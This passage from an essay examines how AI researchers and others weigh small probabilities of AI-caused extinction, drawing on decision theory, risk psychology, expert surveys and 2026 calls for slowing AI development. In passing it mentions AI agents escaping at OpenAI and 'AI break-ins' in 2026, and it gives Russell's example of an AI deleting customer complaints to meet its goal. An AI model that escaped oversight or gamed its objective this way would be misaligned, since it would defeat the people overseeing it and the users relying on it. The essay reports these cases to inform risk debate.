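The sum is infinite, because the value of the dollar grows faster than the probability shrinks. On this reasoning, society should give up nearly everything it has now to make the future slightly better. Dividing all the probabilities by a million would not change this conclusion, since an infinite sum divided by a million is still infinite.

Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed. If the probabilities fell much faster, to 1/2, 1/16 and 1/512 for one, two and three halvings, the sum would be 2 + 1 + 1/8 + …, or a little over 3.

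Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails are hard to avoid. Scientists have to estimate how the climate works from limited evidence. Their uncertainty about the model makes extreme outcomes more likely than any one version of the model would imply, and more data doesn't fully remove the effect. AI forecasters have much less evidence, so they are presumably in a worse position.

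William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck replied in a 2011 symposium. Nordhaus accepted that the choice of distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many real uncertainties don't meet. Pindyck rejected the idea that the value of an extra dollar can grow without limit. If an extra dollar can never be worth more than a million times what it is worth today, the sum in the example is about 3,000. He added that with such a limit, a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

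These replies remove the infinity but leave much of the difficulty. Raising the limit from a million to a billion raises the sum from 3,000 to about 94,000, and no one has a good way to choose between the two limits. In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. For the respondent, the corresponding unknown is X, the badness of extinction. Jones can give X a finite value because people accept small risks of death every day for modest rewards, but X is much harder to limit when future generations count.

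### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

If the future could contain trillions of lives, expected utility may favour bets that are absurdly unlikely to pay off. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But however small the chance that the promise is true, the stranger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

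*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem is hard to escape. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, which looks like a good deal. Each later swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, having had less than one chance in a billion trillion of an unimaginably long life.

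Every theory has one of three odd results. It can be "reckless" and recommend every swap of a slightly lower probability for a much larger prize. It can be "timid" and sometimes rule out a tiny drop in probability however much larger the prize becomes. Or it can allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Jones's model with gamma at 2 is timid about money, since even infinite wealth isn't worth more than a 7.1% risk of extinction. Squaring the probabilities doesn't prevent recklessness, because although a chance of one in a million then gets a weight of one in a trillion, a large enough prize can make up for that.

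Some philosophers accept recklessness, including Hayden Wilkinson, who defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). But in *The unexpected value of the future*, he argues that ordinary expected value can't evaluate the far future, because enormous good and bad possibilities may leave the sum without a definite total, not even an infinite one. He proposes a way to extend expected value theory to such cases.

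Others would ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have argued more recently. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the simplest form of this idea fails because people can divide any outcome into more specific, less likely ones. The respondent's 8%, for example, is about three in a million for each day between now and 2100. Anyone who ignored probabilities below one in 100,000 could ignore extinction on every day, and so ignore it completely. A better version uses the probability of any outcome at least this bad, which is the full 8%.

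Timid theories have other strange consequences. If there is an upper limit on how good the world can be, and enough wonderful things have already happened in distant galaxies, then helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would have almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe.

None of this is a reason to ignore the risk that AI researchers report. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating chances below one in 10,000 as zero, which is a high cut-off by the standards of this debate. The surveys' 5% is 500 times larger, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times larger. Among the estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 discussed earlier, only the public's 1 in 30 million is below Buffon's cut-off. Worrying about a 5% chance of extinction doesn't require a special theory of tiny probabilities, any more than buying fire insurance does.

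One person's effect on the risk can be much smaller. If 10,000 researchers together lowered the risk from 8% to 7%, the average contribution would be one in a million, a hundredth of Buffon's cut-off. Yet if they all ignored their contributions for that reason, the risk would stay at 8%. Kokotajlo (2018) adds in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that most theories that dismiss such efforts would also dismiss wearing a seatbelt, voting and building safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo also warns against claiming that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

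### Gambling with other people's lives

The discussion so far has not distinguished between those who take the gamble and those who bear the risk. Suppose success is worth 1,000 to an AI developer and 10 to an ordinary person, and extinction is worth −500 to both. At a risk of 8%, the gamble has an expected utility of +880 for the developer and −31 for the ordinary person. Even a developer who is completely honest about the odds can have no answer for someone who asks why they should face an 8% chance of death for so small a benefit.

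Contractualists think this question is central to ethics. According to T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The ordinary person has an obvious reason to reject a principle that lets developers take this gamble, and contractualists generally don't let many small gains to other people add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

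The argument is less clear if everyone would share the benefits. In the original bet, each person's prospects have an expected utility of +52. Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that we should judge an action by how it affects each person's prospects beforehand, and by that test nobody seems to have a complaint. Other contractualists consider how people actually end up, so a person who dies can object whatever the odds were. But this would also seem to rule out air travel, since plane crashes occasionally kill people on the ground who never chose to fly.

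People can also disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle much worse, while ice is safe but helps only a little. People may reasonably choose heat for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for the acquaintance unless they know he would take the risk. When choosing for others, they should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be, and they shouldn't rely on most people accepting the gamble if a sizeable minority would not.

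By this standard, a developer who squares the probabilities and values the bet at +8 is not allowed to go ahead if cubing them is also reasonable, because cubing makes the bet worth −33. It is difficult to decide which attitudes to risk are reasonable. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* also bases a general theory of fairness on such caution, and *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* objects that this theory can recommend choices that go against everybody's preferences.

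It is even less clear how to choose for people who don't exist yet. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* points out that today's decisions affect who will live in the future and their attitudes to risk, so there is no fixed group to defer to. Mogensen also denies that respect for other people's attitudes requires caution on behalf of future generations. The case for consent is therefore stronger for the 8 billion people now alive.

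Bostrom's comparison between AI and a risky operation shows why consent matters even when the odds are good. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure that the operation would greatly lengthen the patient's life. Surgeons can operate without asking when the patient is unconscious, but the public can be asked. Someone with a fatal illness could reply that nobody asked them before delaying AI either. Most people see a difference between exposing someone to a new danger and failing to hurry a possible cure, but that difference may be little comfort to someone who will die during the delay.

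No one could get consent from each of 8 billion people, and giving each of them a veto would rule out cars as well as AI. Societies usually let a public authority decide instead. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor, for example, has to convince a regulator that the reactor is safe enough, however confident the company itself is.

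## How people respond to small chances of disaster

Some people dread a small chance of disaster and others ignore it, even when they agree on how likely it is. Psychologists have linked the difference to how people learn about a risk, how vividly they picture the outcome and what they would like to be true. Most of their experiments involved students or members of the public and small sums of money, so the results may not fully apply to AI researchers thinking about extinction.

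### Giving a small chance extra weight

The best-known account of how people choose between risks is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and later revised. According to the theory, people think about gains and losses more than about total wealth, and a loss hurts about twice as much as an equal gain pleases. They also multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the weight on a loss with probability p as:

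w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

When p is 5%, the top of the fraction is about 0.127 and the bottom is about 1.136, so the weight is about 11%.

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 8% | 15% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 95% | 85% |

The formula fits best between 5% and 95%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it completely, so the figure for 1% is less reliable.

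These estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In three one-hour sessions at a computer, they chose between gambles and various certain gains or losses. The median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain, although the expected loss is only $5. (The figure is $8 rather than $11 because, in the theory, losing $100 hurts only about 7.6 times as much as losing $10.) The students received a flat fee, so they never lost any money.

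If the example respondent follows the same pattern, they would give the 8% chance of an extinction-level outcome a weight of 15%. They would give the 65% chance of a good outcome a weight of only 50%, using the slightly different estimate for gains. The respondent thinks a good outcome is about eight times as likely as extinction, but would give it only about three times as much weight in a decision.

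A decision weight is how much an outcome counts in a choice, not how likely someone thinks it is. The student who would pay $8 to avoid the gamble still knows that the chance of losing is 5%. So prospect theory doesn't explain why a researcher writes 8% on a survey, although people can make mistakes when they report a probability. The theory might explain why the same researcher wants precautions that seem excessive for an 8% risk. Buchak's risk-weighted utility also gives outcomes weights that differ from their probabilities, but Buchak defends this as rational, whereas Tversky and Kahneman only describe what people do.

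### Learning about a risk from experience

Parents who look up a childhood vaccine may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor knows the same figure but has probably vaccinated hundreds of children without seeing a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues used this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) to suggest why doctors and parents might disagree about a risk despite having the same information.

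They tested the idea on 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read descriptions of pairs of gambles. The others saw two buttons for each pair and could press them as often as they liked to see what each paid before choosing one to play for real money. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

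Many students in the second group didn't know how bad the gamble could be. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. Someone who samples a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Across all the problems, 78% of these students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

Experience can also change the choices of people who have read the odds. In one demonstration, people repeatedly chose between losing 1 point for certain and a one in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to take the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback they preferred the gamble.

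In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined data on more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Choices based on described odds differed from choices based on sampling outcomes by 10 to 13 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, and much smaller when both were gambles. The main reason was that people stopped sampling too soon, but some of the gap remained even when their samples matched the true odds.

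A doctor who vaccinates enough children will eventually see one have a seizure, but nobody can learn the risk of extinction from experience. *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone thinking about the probability of extinction is alive and so has never experienced it. Suppose 100 civilisations build HLMI and eight of them die out. The 92 survivors would each have a history without extinction, and so would the 20 survivors if 80 had died out.

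AI researchers know about the danger of catastrophe mostly from descriptions, but they know AI's ordinary behaviour from experience. Someone might read Carlsmith's argument and then spend months using systems whose worst fault is inventing a reference. Maier and colleagues cite research in which experience often affected people's choices more than a full description of the odds did. They also cite a review of natural hazards, which concluded that personal experience strongly affects how people see a risk and that the likelihood of a disaster hardly matters.

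This might explain some researchers' optimism, and also why an incident such as the 2026 escapes of AI agents at OpenAI could alarm people who had already accepted in theory that such things might happen. But the people closest to the technology don't all agree. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who both have decades of experience with neural networks, disagree strongly about the danger.

### A game that can end in extinction

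Maier and colleagues built a game to study choices in which one bad outcome prevents any further gains. Players chose 100 times between a safe option, with a 50% chance of winning a penny, and a risky one, with a 47.5% chance of winning ten pence and a 5% chance of "extinction". After extinction they could win nothing more. In one version they kept their earlier winnings, and in the other they lost them.

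When players keep their winnings, extinction makes them lose only what they could have earned in later rounds. The best strategy is therefore to play safe for 56 rounds and take the risk in the remaining 44. This earns about £1.13 on average, compared with 50p for always playing safe and 94p for always taking the risk, but the player has only about a 10% chance of surviving to the end. That is acceptable when only pennies are at stake, but it shows how quickly a repeated 5% risk builds up.

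The 157 players understood the difference between the versions. Halfway through, they took the risk about 47% of the time if they could keep their winnings and 10% of the time if they couldn't. Players who stood to lose everything came close to the best strategy, but the others were far from it because they should still have been playing safe at that point. *Decision making under extinction risk*, which covers three experiments with the game, attributes some of the mistakes to chasing losses, paying too little attention to how much was at stake, and forgetting what could still be won in later rounds.

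Maier and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Perfors and Van Dam on very rare events that wiped out a player's winnings but let them keep playing. People were too cautious when only the riskier option could lead to such an event, and took too many risks when both options could. This might matter for AI, because people who believe that humanity is likely to destroy itself anyway may be more willing to gamble on superintelligence. However, participants in the earlier experiment had to make all their choices in advance, so they couldn't learn from the results as the players in Maier's game could.

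### Paying nothing or paying too much

In insurance experiments, some people ignore a risk that others overreact to. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), participants bid real money for insurance against a 1% to 90% chance of losing $4. Average bids were close to the expected loss except when the chance was 1%. At that level, some people bid nothing, while others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

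McClelland and colleagues then raised the loss to $40, still at a 1% chance. The bids split again and stayed that way for 50 rounds. Fifty rounds gives limited practice with a 1% loss, which has a 61% chance of never happening in that many independent rounds. This kind of split may not show in an average. If half of the participants had bid nothing and half had bid 80 cents, the mean would have been 40 cents, equal to the expected loss, although nobody had bid close to that.

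*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes a similar result with much larger sums. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When participants had only a vague idea of the probability, fewer paid nothing and the rest paid more. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely, which may make people more worried about it on average.

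Outside the laboratory, people commonly seem to ignore the risk. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001) note in *Ignoring Disaster* that people often don't insure against rare, large losses even on very favourable terms. Laboratory studies in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) likewise found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One proposed explanation is that people ignore any probability below a certain threshold. Another is that each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so a large loss seems less bad than its size suggests.

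*Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) attributes the threshold to the effort of finding out how likely a disaster is. Suppose a flood would cost a household $100,000 and insurance costs $150 a year. The owners think the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.2%. Their expected loss is $125 a year, so if they care only about expected cost, they don't buy insurance. Investigating would help only if they learned that the chance was 0.2%, in which case insurance would save them $50 a year. They expect that half the time, so the information is worth $25 a year. If getting it would take more than $25 worth of effort, it is reasonable for them not to investigate, even though they may be uninsured against a serious danger.

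An AI researcher might avoid studying catastrophic risk for a similar reason. The stakes are enormous, but one person may have so little influence over them that weeks of reading would hardly change anything. An 8% risk may be too large for people to ignore in the way McClelland's participants did. Their bids split only at 1%, the lowest chance tested. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below that, but the researchers' 5% is well above it.

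### Unrealistic optimism

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of 42 events with their classmates' chances. The events included owning a home, living past 80, getting lung cancer and having a heart attack before 40. According to *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the students on average rated their chances as higher than their classmates' for good events and lower for bad ones. The average student can't be at less than average risk, so psychologists long took results like these as evidence that people are too optimistic.

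Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a critique published under the same main title, showed that people with no bias at all could produce this pattern. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the problem with imaginary people who know their own futures. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Asked to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, those 6% would answer +3. The other 94% might answer −1, meaning slightly less likely than average. The mean is:

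0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76

A psychologist would call this group optimistic, although everyone in it is right. The answers would balance only if the future patients answered more than +15, which the scale doesn't allow. A small sample adds to this imbalance because it is more likely to include too few future patients than too many.

Rare good events can help distinguish real optimism from a statistical artifact. Most people won't experience these events, which makes unbiased people look pessimistic, whereas real optimists should still overestimate their chances. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* reports that people are pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones. It attributes this to people concentrating on their own chances and forgetting that a rare event is rare for everyone else too.

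Harris and colleagues also ran experiments that avoid the problem. In one, 95 people looked at a grid of infected and clean hospital beds. Some estimated their own chance of getting an infected bed, and others estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. People didn't give themselves better odds than others gave Sarah. In another, 389 Americans estimated probabilities in two imaginary situations, one of which involved a container falling from the air, possibly into a city's water supply. Participants gave higher probabilities when the outcome was bad, such as poison killing thousands of people, than when it was harmless, such as a slight change in the water's taste, even though the odds were the same. It made no clear difference whether the outcome would affect the participants themselves.

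This "severity effect" is more relevant to AI than Weinstein's result. If everyone dies, nobody does better than average, so people can't be unrealistically optimistic about extinction in Weinstein's sense. But the severity of extinction alone might raise the probability people give it.

Weinstein's comparison could apply to AI companies, each of which may believe that its own models are safer than average. But most of them could be right. If one company in ten is going to cause a disaster, the other nine are safer than average.

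The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues studied optimism in how people change their minds. Participants estimated their own chance of suffering various misfortunes, learned the average person's chance, and then estimated their own again. They changed their estimates more when the news was good than when it was bad. Critics who built on Harris and Hahn's work argued that this pattern, too, could occur without bias.

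For example, suppose a healthy man knows that his odds of getting a disease are half the average person's. If he thought the average risk was 30% and learns that it is 20%, his estimate of his own risk should fall from 17.6% to 11.1%, or 6.5 points. If he thought it was 10% and learns that it is 20%, his estimate should rise from 5.3% to 11.1%, or 5.8 points. He responds more to the good news even though he calculates correctly both times. Sharot and Neil Garrett replied with further tests, in which the asymmetry remained after they corrected for such problems. Because of this dispute, Sharot's results only weakly support the idea that AI researchers accept reassuring evidence too easily.

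### Wishful thinking

Wishful thinking is a narrower idea: wanting an outcome makes a person think it more likely, whether or not they compare themselves with anyone else. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the experiments in 2007 and found less evidence for it than many people expect. The clearest effect came from a card game in which participants knew how many cards in a deck were marked and predicted whether the next card would be marked. They predicted a marked card more often when it would win them money. When experimenters asked for a probability instead, the evidence that desire affected the answer was much weaker.

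If this applies to AI, desire could affect the prediction "AI will go well" more than it affects the 65% probability on which the prediction is based. A researcher whose career and shares depend on AI might give a reasonable probability in a survey and an overconfident prediction on stage in the same week.

People may also differ in how prone they are to wishful thinking. In *Measuring Wishful Thinking*, Eichelberger separated wishful thinkers from "realistic optimists" and asked both to predict their own performance on a task. Wishful thinkers thought success was more likely when it mattered to them, while realistic optimists gave similar estimates either way. An AI researcher could therefore be optimistic without wishful thinking, but this would be hard to tell from a single survey answer, because no one can ask the researcher to forecast a future they don't care about.

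### Dread and probability

In 2001, the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues proposed that people's feelings about a risk often differ from their considered judgments, and that when this happens, the feelings tend to determine what people do. They called this idea "risk as feelings". A person can be terrified of flying while believing it is safe. Feelings depend on how easily someone can picture the outcome, and someone picturing a plane crash sees the same thing whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in ten million.

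Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for cases in which people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to its likelihood. For example, in an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant said they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For a $20 fine, the amounts were $1 and $18. Making the risk 99 times as high raised the amount by only 43% for the shock, but made it 18 times as large for the fine.

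Sunstein worried that governments would respond to vivid fears with laws that weren't worth their cost. The same insensitivity to probability can produce indifference when a danger feels abstract. A researcher who imagines their children dying may react almost as strongly to a 1% chance of extinction as to a 20% chance, while a colleague who thinks of extinction only as an item in a survey may feel very little at either probability. The two could behave very differently even if both put the chance at 8%.

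### How bad extinction seems

People also disagree about what would make extinction bad. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a question by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most agreed that the first was best and the last was worst. They then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying.

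Going from no catastrophe to 80% of people dying adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%. But humanity can recover from losing 80% of its members. Anyone who thinks the second difference is worse therefore considers extinction uniquely bad, presumably because it also ends humanity's future.

| Participants and question | Considered extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| British adults, plain question | 23% |
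| British adults, the same question about zebras | 44% |
| British adults, people become infertile instead of dying | 47% |
| British adults, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% |
| British adults, survivors eventually reach a utopia | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk, plain question | 86% |

The percentages leave out people who ranked the three outcomes in an unexpected order. An American sample gave similar answers, with 19% for the plain question and 67% for the utopia question. Schubert and colleagues think most people focus on the immediate deaths and don't consider the future unless prompted.

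In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the better people expected the future to be if humanity survived, the worse they considered extinction (correlation 0.51). People who described themselves as more optimistic in general also considered extinction worse (correlation 0.32). Hope and fear about AI may therefore be linked, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and make everyone rich thinks humanity has more to lose than someone who expects the future to be only slightly better than the present.

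Of these groups, the people devoted to reducing existential risk most resemble AI safety researchers. But Schubert and colleagues recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and the 86% figure covers only 28 of them. They may have joined the cause because of their view of extinction, or adopted that view after joining.

People can take the risk of human extinction seriously without ranking its prevention above everything else. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but participants thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention should be society's very highest priority. They still wanted much more money spent on prevention, and arguments did little to change their priorities.

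### Whether experts react differently

Professionals also show patterns found among students. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers choices based on the next day's movement in the stock market. As many people do in the Allais paradox, 53% chose a certain $25,000 over a gamble for $75,000 but preferred the gamble when both options were made equally less certain. In another study, experienced oil executives overweighted small probabilities, though the money was hypothetical. Hertwig and colleagues cite evidence that doctors make good use of disease rates they have learned from their own patients, but not of rates they have only read about.

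These professionals had relevant experience, but the experiments didn't involve extinction. None of the experiments described here tested how AI researchers respond to a small chance of an AI catastrophe. The closest evidence comes from people who work on existential risk, and it concerns how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is.

People may overestimate the chances of both good and bad outcomes compared with neutral ones, a bias that would explain the combination of optimism and fear about AI unusually well. Harris and colleagues mention research by Joachim Vosgerau that found this pattern. Someone with this bias would put too much probability on AI producing a utopia and on it killing everyone, and too little on the ordinary futures in between. However, another team failed to reproduce the result for good outcomes. If people overestimate only bad outcomes, the bias would explain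 the fear but not the optimism.

Other biases could explain only the optimism. A researcher could become too hopeful after years of working with AI systems that have never killed anyone, or because they want their work to succeed. But the example respondent may have formed both judgments without any of these biases, for instance by multiplying the chances of the steps a disaster would require. Evidence that a bias exists doesn't show which people have it, and a biased person's estimate can still be right.

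The biases also seem too small to explain the largest disagreements. Under prospect theory, people give a 5% risk roughly twice its weight, and this affects their decisions more than their credences. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. A preference for good news or a dread of bad news might shift either group's estimate somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from their different theories about how AI will develop.

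Researchers could fairly easily test whether AI experts show the severity effect. They could show every expert the same safety record for an imaginary AI model and ask how likely the model is to make a serious error in its next thousand tasks. They would tell half of the experts that the model recommends films and the other half that it controls a power grid. Higher estimates for the power grid would suggest that dread was affecting the experts' probabilities.

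## What these experts ask for and how they act

If AI researchers sincerely give catastrophe a several percent chance, that belief should affect which policies they support and perhaps how they live. Most want more work on safety, but they have been more divided about slowing AI down. Their private decisions, including financial ones, would reveal little about their estimates.

### Safety research and speed in 2023

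In October 2023, AI Impacts asked roughly half of its survey respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, meaning research that aims mainly to reduce AI's risks rather than improve its abilities. Grace and colleagues report that 70% wanted it prioritised more than it was then, up from 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys, so support for safety research grew without a visible rise in the typical risk estimate. More priority was easy to support, though, because the question didn't mention what society would have to give up for it.

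AI Impacts also described a problem raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a very capable AI may follow people's instructions exactly without giving them what they wanted. An AI told to reduce the number of customer complaints, for example, might delete them. Among respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers are consistent if many respondents expected the work to become easier once more advanced systems existed to test it on.

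Opinion about speed was split. AI Impacts asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

- much slower: 5%
- somewhat slower: 30%
- the current speed: 27%
- somewhat faster: 23%
- much faster: 16%

Slightly more people chose faster than slower progress. Yet 58% of the full sample gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If the people who answered the speed question were typical, at least 23% of researchers saw a risk that large and still didn't choose a slowdown. Fear of losing to a rival can't explain this, because respondents were told to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. Some may have thought that a delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, as in several versions of Bostrom's model, or that slower progress wouldn't make AI any safer.

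More than half of respondents (55%) also said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can believe this and still give extinction a 5% chance, just as a doctor can think that a drug is dangerous and that most of the rumours about it are false.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

By late 2026, more researchers seem to have wanted a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In 2023 only 35% chose slower progress, but they were asked what would make them most optimistic, not what policy they favoured, so the comparison is rough. The 2026 figure also combines people who would be content with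 a few months' delay and people who want companies to stop altogether.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A later version of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,386. It begins with the hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", and then warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. (In 2023, the median respondent to AI Impacts gave about an even chance that an argument of this kind was right. It held that once AI did nearly all research, technology could progress more than ten times as fast within five years.)

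The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They don't ask any company to slow down now, promise to slow down themselves, say what evidence should trigger a slowdown, or give a probability of catastrophe. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

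That can be a sensible position for an optimist. If the example respondent values extinction at −200, going ahead at a risk of 8% is worth +13.9, as before, compared with 0 for giving up AI, so they wouldn't stop today. But suppose the next year of research will reveal whether the risk is 2%, which they consider 75% likely, or 26%. If nobody can stop, going ahead is still worth +13.9. If people can stop after bad news, then in a quarter of cases they avoid a gamble worth −28, which raises the value of going ahead now to +20.9. The respondent should therefore want the means to stop, even though they expect not to use them.

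The statement's vagueness probably helped it attract signatures from people with very different estimates. Signing it means thinking that a slowdown might become necessary, which is compatible with a p(doom) of 1% or 50%. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, expected enormous benefits, including cures for diseases, but only if people built the tools before they needed them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the aim but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

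Some company leaders have gone further than the statement. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* reports that in September Amodei called on AI companies, including Anthropic, to slow down. EconoTimes asks in the headline whether this was a safety pause or a "strategic retreat", which is a fair question because a limit on everyone's speed can also protect the companies that are already ahead.

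The US government has been less receptive. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's position: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

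### A risk above their own limit

Few surveys ask people both how large the risk is and how large a risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners both questions between April and July 2026. Nearly all had some experience of AI policy, risk or strategy, but they aren't typical AI researchers, and 87% had worked for the US government.

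In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked respondents for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. About a quarter put it at 10% or more, and most of the rest put it lower, typically between 1% and 5%. The researchers then asked how high a risk of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for the economic and strategic advantages of leading the world in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to give one.

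The result that attracted the most attention is that, of the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk and their own limit, 61% put the risk at or above that limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes the limit as the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. The 61% is about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. Respondents chose from ranges, and about nine of the 34 picked the same range for both answers, so someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4% could be among those nine. Only about 25 people clearly thought the risk was higher than they would accept.

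Even those 25 might not want the United States to stop pushing for leadership. Suppose one of them puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if the country keeps pushing and 4.5% if it stops, because other countries would continue. If their limit is 3%, the risk is too high in both cases, and stopping would lower it by only half a percentage point. The survey had no question about how much American restraint would reduce the risk, so it can't show what they want the government to do.

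Recruitment also calls for caution, because the institute found participants through professional networks and their recommendations, which may have favoured people who already worry about AI. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which runs a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. On the other hand, the survey closed before most of the public had heard about the summer's AI break-ins, and Tkeshelashvili thinks that news would have influenced the answers.

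Respondents agreed far more about specific rules than about acceptable percentages. Almost all (96%) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% wanted to forbid AI systems from independently starting military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. People can support such rules without agreeing on a p(doom), because they seem worthwhile at almost any level of risk. The respondents' worries about speed contrast with official policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

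### What interest rates might reveal

Surveys and statements cost people very little, so some economists have looked for evidence in what people do with their money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that interest rates should rise if investors expect powerful AI soon, whether they think it will be wonderful or fatal. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that market prices reflect the available information.)

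The argument starts with a person deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it out:

1. If AI is about to make everyone rich, an extra dollar later will matter less than an extra dollar now.
2. If AI is about to kill everyone, a dollar saved for later may never be of any use.
3. So people who expect either outcome want to save less and borrow more.
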